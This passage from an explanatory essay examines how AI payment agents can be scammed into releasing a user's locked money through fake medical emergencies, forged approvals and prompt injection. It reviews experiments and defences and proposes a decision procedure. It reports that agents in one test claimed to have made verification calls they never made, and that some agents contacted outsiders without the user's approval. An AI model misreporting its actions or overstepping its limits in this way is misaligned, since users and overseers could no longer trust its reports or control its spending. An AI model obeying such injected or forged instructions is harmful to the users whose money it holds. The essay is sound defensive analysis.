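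When the models also received a fact-check and a warning about the source, they passed on far fewer false documents. Eight models passed on none, and the worst passed on 31.7%. Larger models weren't always better at using this information. The result is encouraging for an agent that gets an answer from a clinic's billing office, since most models gave weight to the contrary evidence. However, Schlichtkrull supplied that evidence, while the agents in the SEA test had to look for it themselves and usually didn't.

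### Testing an agent with a rule and an exception

Some experiments test whether false claims can get an agent to break an explicit restriction. Wu, Hong and colleagues included tasks in which a website's request conflicted with the user's stated goal, for instance because the user had told the agent not to share personal data. The attacks succeeded about 54% of the time in these tasks, compared with 81% when the request fitted the goal.

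The same researchers added a separate program that compared each action with the user's instructions and known facts before allowing it. This reduced successful attacks by 78.1%, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. General safety advice in the agent's instructions was the least effective of the five defences they compared. The advice in ScamWorld worked far better, perhaps because newer models follow it more reliably or because the signs of fraud there were easier to find.

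Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian got better results when the user set an explicit boundary. They gave agents messages that combined a permitted request with a request to contact an outsider, which the user hadn't approved. When the user had described only what was allowed, GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also said that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

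This is good evidence that users should state their limits, but it doesn't show that those limits will hold up against a scam, because nobody in this test lied about having the user's approval. "Ask me first" is a rule with an exception for whatever the user approves, and forging approvals was a very effective way to exploit that kind of exception in the other experiment.

Other tests do use false emergencies against rules. *Mind the GAP* (2026) includes invented medical emergencies and deadlines meant to get an agent past restrictions on data, and *ASTRA* (2025) includes false urgency among the pressures on agents such as coding assistants and cleaning robots. In these scenarios, a caller who claims an emergency is asking the agent to break a rule. An owner who writes "except in a medical emergency" has told the agent that a real emergency is a reason to pay, so refusing every such claim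 would no longer be right.

None of these experiments measures how an agent applies a lock with an emergency clause, and none includes a deceived user who argues with the agent after it warns her, as the grandmother does when she insists that the surgeon is real. The ScamWorld agents often cited the user's request as their reason for going ahead despite a concern, so they might resist even less if a user repeated the request. But they might also warn her more forcefully if they could talk to her, and the existing results don't show which is more likely.

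Newer models seem somewhat better, at least within OpenAI's range. GPT-5.4 resisted forged approvals more often than GPT-5.2. On the Chinese SEA tasks, GPT-6 barely improved on GPT-5.4, with 27 successful attacks out of 160 compared with 29. GPT-6 did better when the attacker also used prompt injection, which succeeded in 42.5% of tasks against GPT-6 and 68.8% against GPT-5.4. ScamWorld mostly tested fast, inexpensive models, and companies already sell stronger ones that may do better. Greater ability would help most when a false story contains a flaw or can be checked with a phone call, but it would not help when every available check gives the same result for real and false cases.

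Researchers could adapt the SEA tasks to test the missing case. They would give each agent the 48-hour rule with either a vague medical exception or one that names who must confirm the emergency and how much the agent may release. Half of the emergencies would be real. In some runs the false relative would message the agent, and in others a simulated user who believed the story would ask for the money and reject the first warning. They would count releases in false emergencies separately from refusals in real ones, and record whether the agent made the calls it reported. On the same assumptions as in the proposed trial with older adults, they would need about 220 false emergencies for each version of the exception, but they wouldn't have to deceive anyone over 65.

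## Release mechanisms and how an agent could combine them

In the experiments, agents often had a way to check a story and didn't use it. Phone makers, banks and pension funds have built release procedures that work the same way whether or not anyone is suspicious. Each procedure stops some fabricated emergencies, misses others and delays release in some real ones.

### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

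A thief who has an iPhone and knows its passcode can try to take over the owner's Apple account. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes a delay that guards against this. Away from familiar places such as home or work, anyone who wants to change the account password must pass a face or fingerprint scan, wait an hour and pass a second scan. The owner can use that hour to mark the phone as lost. Switching the protection off triggers the same delay, so the thief can't avoid the wait by disabling it first.

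Members of Singapore's Central Provident Fund (CPF) can lock withdrawals at once but have to wait 12 hours to lift the lock. Changes to a member's contact details also take 12 hours, according to CPF Board's *What are the anti-scam security measures available to CPF members?* This delay makes it harder for a thief to redirect the fund's warnings to himself.

These delays protect against someone acting without the owner's knowledge, but a deceived owner will pass both scans and wait the 12 hours. By default, Apple's delay doesn't apply at home, where a carer who has seen the owner type her passcode may be alone with the phone. Owners can require the delay everywhere.

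In a real emergency, 12 hours may be too long, and withdrawing in person is even slower. A CPF member usually waits about a week for an appointment and then up to five working days for the money. Even Apple's one-hour delay causes trouble. *Mobile*, a support page of the University System of New Hampshire (USNH), warns that staff at USNH walk-up desks can't properly troubleshoot a phone while the delay is running.

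### A wait during which the owner can object

Password managers need a way to grant access when the owner can't respond. Bitwarden's *Add & Manage Trusted Emergency Contacts* explains how an owner names a contact and chooses a waiting time of at least one day. If the contact asks for access, the owner can approve or refuse. If she does neither before the wait ends, the contact gets access.

Granting access when the owner doesn't respond lets someone help her after a stroke. If she is well and reading her email, she can refuse a dishonest nephew's request. But he can wait until she is in hospital, or delete the notification if he can get into her inbox. According to Bitwarden's *Emergency Access*, refusing a request doesn't remove the contact, so he can ask again.

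The possible damage depends on how much access the owner offered her emergency contact. A contact who uses "takeover" access replaces her master password and removes her two-step login. She then needs the contact's new password to get back in, according to Bitwarden's *Request & Grant Emergency Access*.

An owner's veto doesn't stop a scammer who has convinced the owner, and a one-day minimum wait doesn't help when a hospital wants a deposit tonight. An agent could still use a narrower version, in which it treats the owner's silence as permission for a small payment to a hospital but never for giving another person control of the account.

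### Checking through a separate channel

Families can call the relative on a known number. They can also agree on a secret word, as Michigan Public (2024) and the FBI recommend. The National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests calling another family member if the relative can't be reached, and says a demand for secrecy is a reason to hang up.

Calling the grandson's own phone exposes a scammer who has cloned his voice, because the scammer can't answer that phone. An agent can make the call while the user is still talking to the scammer, when she may be too frightened to do it herself. A secret word is a weaker check because a caller can say he is in too much pain to remember it, and that could be true of a real grandson.

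The agent needs to have the number before the emergency begins. The thieves who robbed Kelly, the Singaporean retiree, saved a number in her phone as "Police Station", so an agent that relied on her contact list would have called the thieves. The agent should keep its own copy of important numbers and, as the CPF does with contact details, wait before accepting changes. To call a hospital, it should use the number in an official directory rather than the one on the invoice.

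The check fails if the person who answers is an accomplice or believes the same lie. It also takes time, and a hospital may refuse to discuss a patient with an AI agent. The agent can instead ask the billing office whether a particular bank account and payment reference belong to the hospital, which the office can answer without revealing anything about the patient.

### A second person's approval

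The British bank Monzo lets customers set a daily allowance above which a transfer needs an extra check. A customer can pass the check by being in a saved location, scanning a code she keeps away from her phone, or asking a trusted contact whether the payment looks safe. She must set up at least two of these controls but only has to pass one, according to Monzo's *How to set up and manage Added Security*. If the contact finds the payment suspicious, Monzo passes on the warning, but the customer can still continue with a different control, according to *Added Security*. If no control is available, she can record a short video of herself.

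The video is a sensible fallback in a real emergency, and the customer keeps control of her money. But a scam victim who takes the call at home can pass the location check without talking to anyone else. Monzo's controls therefore protect customers better against phone theft than against persuasive callers.

The CPF's trusted contacts can't block anything either, but they receive notices of changes to withdrawal limits, according to the CPF Board (2026). A higher limit takes 12 hours to take effect, so a contact who reads the notice promptly has time to call.

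NASAA (2026), the association of American state securities regulators, suggested ways to make trusted contacts more reliable when it commented on FINRA's proposed changes to the rules for brokerages. It wants firms to confirm that they are speaking to the person the customer named before they disclose anything, and to ask customers at least once a year whether that person is still the right choice. It also suggests a backup contact in case the first is unreachable or "compromised".

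NASAA worries that the proposed term "emergency contact" will confuse people, because a customer may want one person at her hospital bed and a different person to know about her finances. An exception for medical emergencies involves both roles, so an agent should ask her separately whom she wants for each.

Even if the caller really is the daughter, she may be dishonest. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit, found scams by strangers in about 80% of the elder exploitation reports it analysed and theft by a trusted person in about 20%. When it reviewed banks' reports of such theft, adult children were the culprits in nearly 40% of cases. If that share holds for all the theft reports, roughly 8% of the total involved an adult child, and under-reporting may hide more. Calling a daughter probably helps far more often than it hurts, but her word shouldn't be enough when she made the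 request or would receive the money.

A contact can misuse the role without stealing anything. If the daughter could veto payments, she could keep her mother from hiring a lawyer or moving to another town. Letting contacts only confirm an emergency avoids this, because a refusal then only means the payment waits the usual 48 hours.

An owner who names two contacts can let either one confirm an emergency or require both. Suppose each answers the phone at night 70% of the time, independently of the other. The agent will then reach at least one of them 91% of the time, but both only 49% of the time. Accepting either one's confirmation is therefore much better in a real emergency, but it also means that a scammer needs to fool only one contact, or that one contact could betray the owner without the other's help.

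### Capping the amount and choosing the payee

CPF members start with an online withdrawal limit of S$2,000 a day, which they can raise to S$50,000. A daily limit slows a thief but doesn't cap the total, so even at the starting limit, a victim who believes a story for a month could lose S$60,000.

Documentation from the payments company Dakota describes a similar gap in limits for AI agents. If each payee has a separate budget, every new payee increases the total the agent can spend. With a limit of $5,000 per payee, a scammer with four bank accounts could receive $20,000. Dakota therefore lets users remove payees freely but requires an overall spending limit before they add a new payee.

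An overall ceiling works the same way against a stranger and a dishonest daughter, and nobody has to work out who is lying. However, it disadvantages people whose real emergencies are expensive, as the earlier calculation showed.

The agent can also restrict who gets paid. Members can activate the CPF's Safety Switch by phone if they think they have been scammed. It stops all payments to their own bank accounts but lets recurring payments to housing and insurance organisations continue. Members don't fall behind on their home loans, and a scammer gains nothing from those payments. An emergency exception could similarly pay a hospital's billing office but not a surgeon's private account.

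Paying the hospital directly stops anyone who needs to receive the money himself, such as a fake grandson. If the agent pays a real hospital by mistake, the owner can probably get a refund. The agent should ask the hospital to send refunds only to the account that paid. Otherwise, a scammer could get the owner to overpay a real bill and then collect the difference.

A scammer can respond by setting up a fake clinic with its own website and bank account. Real emergencies also involve costs that hospitals don't bill for, such as a relative's flight or medicine from a pharmacy, and some small clinics may only accept cash.

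### Limits enforced outside the model

A persuasive message may lead an agent to exceed a $5,000 limit that exists only in its instructions. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google has donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, puts such limits in a signed digital document called a mandate. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that an open mandate records the user's conditions before the exact purchase is known, while a closed mandate authorises one amount for one purchase.

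According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the conditions can include permitted payees, a range of amounts, a total budget and a range of dates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the user to approve them on a screen that no language model controls, and requires ordinary software run by the merchant and the payment companies to check each payment against them. If the woman had signed a mandate for up to $5,000 to three local hospitals, an agent that believed the fake surgeon would have no valid authorisation to pay him.

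Emergencies are hard to cover with an AP2 mandate. A user can't know in advance which hospital to list, since she may need one in a town she has never visited. AP2 also recommends that an open mandate expire once the agent has had time to finish its task, but an emergency exception might go unused for years. She could sign a new mandate when the emergency arises, but by then she may be unconscious, or a scammer may be telling her what to sign.

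Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine, so they built their own for *Beyond the Mandate*. They conclude that a valid signature doesn't show that a payment reflects what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information that led to it.

Other designs address prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that software should separate instructions from data, and that fixed rules should decide when an agent may follow new instructions it finds. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a way to do this by splitting the agent into one part that reads untrusted text but can't take important actions, and another that can take them but never sees the text. The first part could extract a hospital's name and an amount from an invoice, and ordinary software could look up the hospital's account. A hidden instruction to pay someone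 else would never reach the part that makes payments. A false amount could still get through, so the agent would also need a cap on payments.

*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) places a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate rejects a payment if the recipient's details appear only in untrusted text, such as an email. Suresh and Gao tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacks on agents that do banking, travel and office tasks. GPT-5.4 carried out the attacker's action in 33% of cases without the gate and in none with it. When there was no attack, the gate reduced the share of tasks completed by 7.2 percentage points. With the older GPT-4o, 5% of attacks succeeded despite the gate, partly because some sensitive details or untrusted sources weren't marked in the policy.

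The gate accepts what the user says as trusted input, so if she reads out the scammer's account number, the payment passes this check. It would also block a payment to a real foreign hospital whose details arrived only by email, until the agent found those details in a source the policy lists as trusted.

Each refusal lowers the agent's trust score. Under the example banking policy and default settings that Suresh and Gao publish, one refusal would reduce the score from 0.8 to 0.56. The agent needs 0.8 to send money, and it would take nearly 80 normal actions to recover. An agent that first tried a wrong account number for a real hospital might then be unable to pay the correct account.

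### A decision procedure

An agent could combine these mechanisms so that each covers some of the cases another misses. Suppose that, when there is no emergency, the 76-year-old woman answers the questions that "except in a medical emergency" left open. The exception will cover treatment that she, her daughter or her grandson needs within 48 hours. The agent may release up to $5,000 in any 90 days, only to a hospital or clinic. The limit rises to $15,000 if the hospital confirms the bill and either her daughter or an old friend approves. Nobody can approve a payment that they requested or would receive. Her bank enforces the limits and gets that person's approval directly, so the agent can't invent it.

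When a request arrives, the agent would then do the following:

1. Work out what the request would change. If the owner or her bank wants to tighten the lock, do it at once and keep regular bills going. If the request would loosen the rule itself, apply the waiting period for rule changes. If it would release money under the exception, go on to step 2.
2. List the facts that the release depends on, including who is ill, why treatment can't wait, who should be paid and how much. Count a fact as verified only if it comes through a separate channel. The user's word is good evidence of what she wants, but not of an accident she heard about from a caller.
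3. Find the hospital in an independent directory and ask its billing office to confirm the account and payment reference. If it does, release the smallest amount that will get treatment started, within the cap. Otherwise, release nothing yet.
4. Start the remaining checks immediately by calling the patient, other relatives and a contact with no stake in the payment.
5. Tell the user how much the agent has paid, how much it is holding and why, and what would release the rest.
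6. Have the software that enforces the limits record the evidence and the decision, and review them with the user and a contact within a week.

Step 3 lets the agent pay before it has confirmed the whole story. This is risky but reasonable when the payee is a real hospital, because the owner can probably recover a mistaken deposit and a delay could do permanent harm. If a check contradicts the story, the agent should stop.

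The record in step 6 shouldn't come from the agent's own account, since agents in the SEA test reported calls they never made. In Suresh and Gao's design, the gate creates the record in the same step as the decision.

### A stroke abroad

The woman has a stroke on holiday in Portugal and can't speak. A hospital emails the agent to ask for a $9,000 deposit. The agent ignores the account number in the email, finds the hospital in an official directory and calls its billing office, which confirms the account and the reference. The agent pays $5,000 and starts calling her contacts and her travel insurer. Her friend answers and approves the other $4,000. The agent can do all this without hearing from the woman because she agreed to these terms in advance.

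The procedure fails if the hospital won't accept part of the deposit and neither contact answers. It also fails if she is in a small island clinic that isn't listed in any directory and asks for payment to the doctor's personal account. The agent could ask the insurer to guarantee the bill, but if the insurer can't, the agent will be withholding money she would certainly want it to spend. She could reduce this risk by raising the $5,000 limit before she travels.

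### A fake grandson

The woman asks the agent to send $9,000 to a surgeon. The agent knows she wants to pay, but all its information about the accident comes from the man on the phone. The payee is a private individual, so the agent doesn't release the money and offers to pay the hospital instead. It then calls the grandson on the number it has on file. If he answers from work, the agent can put him through to her.

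If he doesn't answer, the agent tries her daughter and the hospital the caller named. If it still has no answer when the 48 hours run out, her rule allows the payment. She could add a condition that keeps the money locked until she has spoken to her grandson on his usual number. Her friend could lift that condition if he really can't talk.

The caller can also ask for $900, which is below the $1,000 threshold for the wait. The agent can deal with this by counting all payments to new payees over a week towards the threshold. If the caller avoids the agent by sending her to the bank for cash, only the bank can deal with it.

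### A "safe account" call

A caller claims to be from the woman's bank and says criminals have got into her account, so she must move $60,000 to a new one. The agent freezes payments to new payees, except emergency payments to hospitals, and calls the bank on the number it has on file.

The caller may then persuade her to switch the agent off. The bank therefore has to treat switching it off as loosening the lock, and keep the limits in place for as long as it would after any other rule change.

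A freeze does little harm only if it ends promptly once the danger has passed. The CPF's Safety Switch can take three to five working days to lift, according to DollarsAndSense's *Trusted Contacts And Safety Switch*. According to NASAA, people who commented on an earlier model law warned that long holds on American accounts could lead to unpaid bills and disrupted medical care, including cases in which older people split or stopped their prescribed medication because their money was delayed.

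### A daughter who invents a medical bill

The daughter sends the agent a $4,200 invoice for her mother's urgent dental surgery, says she has already paid it, and asks to be reimbursed. Even if the surgery was real, it is over and nobody needs treatment in the next 48 hours, so the exception doesn't apply and the agent keeps to the ordinary wait. During the wait, it asks the dentist about the invoice and asks the mother, without her daughter on the line, whether she had the surgery. If the daughter is honest, the wait delays her reimbursement by two days.

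A more careful daughter could set up a "home-care clinic" with a partner, get it listed in a directory and have the partner answer the phone. The agent would find the listing, and the partner would confirm the bill. The cap would limit the loss to $5,000 every 90 days, which is still about $20,000 a year. She could also copy Richardson and ask for a few hundred pounds or dollars a week without claiming an emergency.

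The review with the friend is most likely to catch either scheme, since the friend may know the woman has never had a home-care nurse. If the woman has no such friend, or the daughter has cut her off from everyone else, the agent can only limit the loss and perhaps report its suspicions to the bank.

### Should the criteria be secret?

A scammer who knows the rules for lifting a protection can write his story to fit them, which is a reason to keep them secret. Apple partly does this. Fast Company Middle East reports that iPhones don't show users which places count as familiar. But people may turn off a protection they can't predict, and then it no longer protects them. Users complained that the phone had locked them out of changes for an hour because it didn't recognise where they were, and one said they were disabling the feature for now.

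Keeping the criteria secret also works badly when the owner is the person being deceived. If she knows them, the scammer can get her to tell him. If she doesn't, she can't plan for an emergency or notice when the agent misapplies her rule.

The agent should therefore rely mainly on rules that are hard to get around even when everyone knows them, such as paying only hospitals it has looked up. A family's secret word and the exact questions the agent will ask lose much of their value once a scammer knows them.

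Outsiders also don't need to see the whole rule. AP2 requires an agent to show a merchant only the conditions relevant to the payment. A clinic could check that it is a permitted payee without seeing the other names on the list, though it might learn the maximum payment and request the full amount.

Explaining a refusal raises the same problem, because the caller may be listening. NASAA wants firms to tell customers what caused the concern, such as a newly added payee. While the caller is on the line, the agent could say only that it will pay the hospital once the billing office confirms the account. It could give her the rest of its reasons after he hangs up.

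### Changing the rule on a calm day

The woman must be able to change the rule later. A workable arrangement would let her tighten it instantly and loosen it with a week's delay, with a notice to both contacts. The contacts could ask her about the change but couldn't block it. If she asks to loosen the rule while an emergency request is pending, the week would start only once the emergency request is settled.

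A patient scammer might have the user remove her contacts before she changes anything else, and CPF members can remove theirs at any time. But the user may need to remove a contact quickly, such as a dishonest daughter. The agent could end a removed contact's powers at once and tell the other contact, so that someone outside the conversation always hears of the change. If she removes both, the second removal would take effect after a week.

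The yearly check that NASAA recommends for trusted contacts would be a good time to revise the rest of the rule. The agent could show her every payment it delayed that year, what each turned out to be for and any harm the delay caused her. It could also call both contacts late one evening, with their consent, to see whether they answer. If neither does, she may want to raise the amount the agent can release without them, or choose a contact who is easier to reach at night.

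She should also decide who may change the rule if she loses the capacity to change it herself. If she chooses her daughter, she could require her friend to agree to any change that would let more money out.
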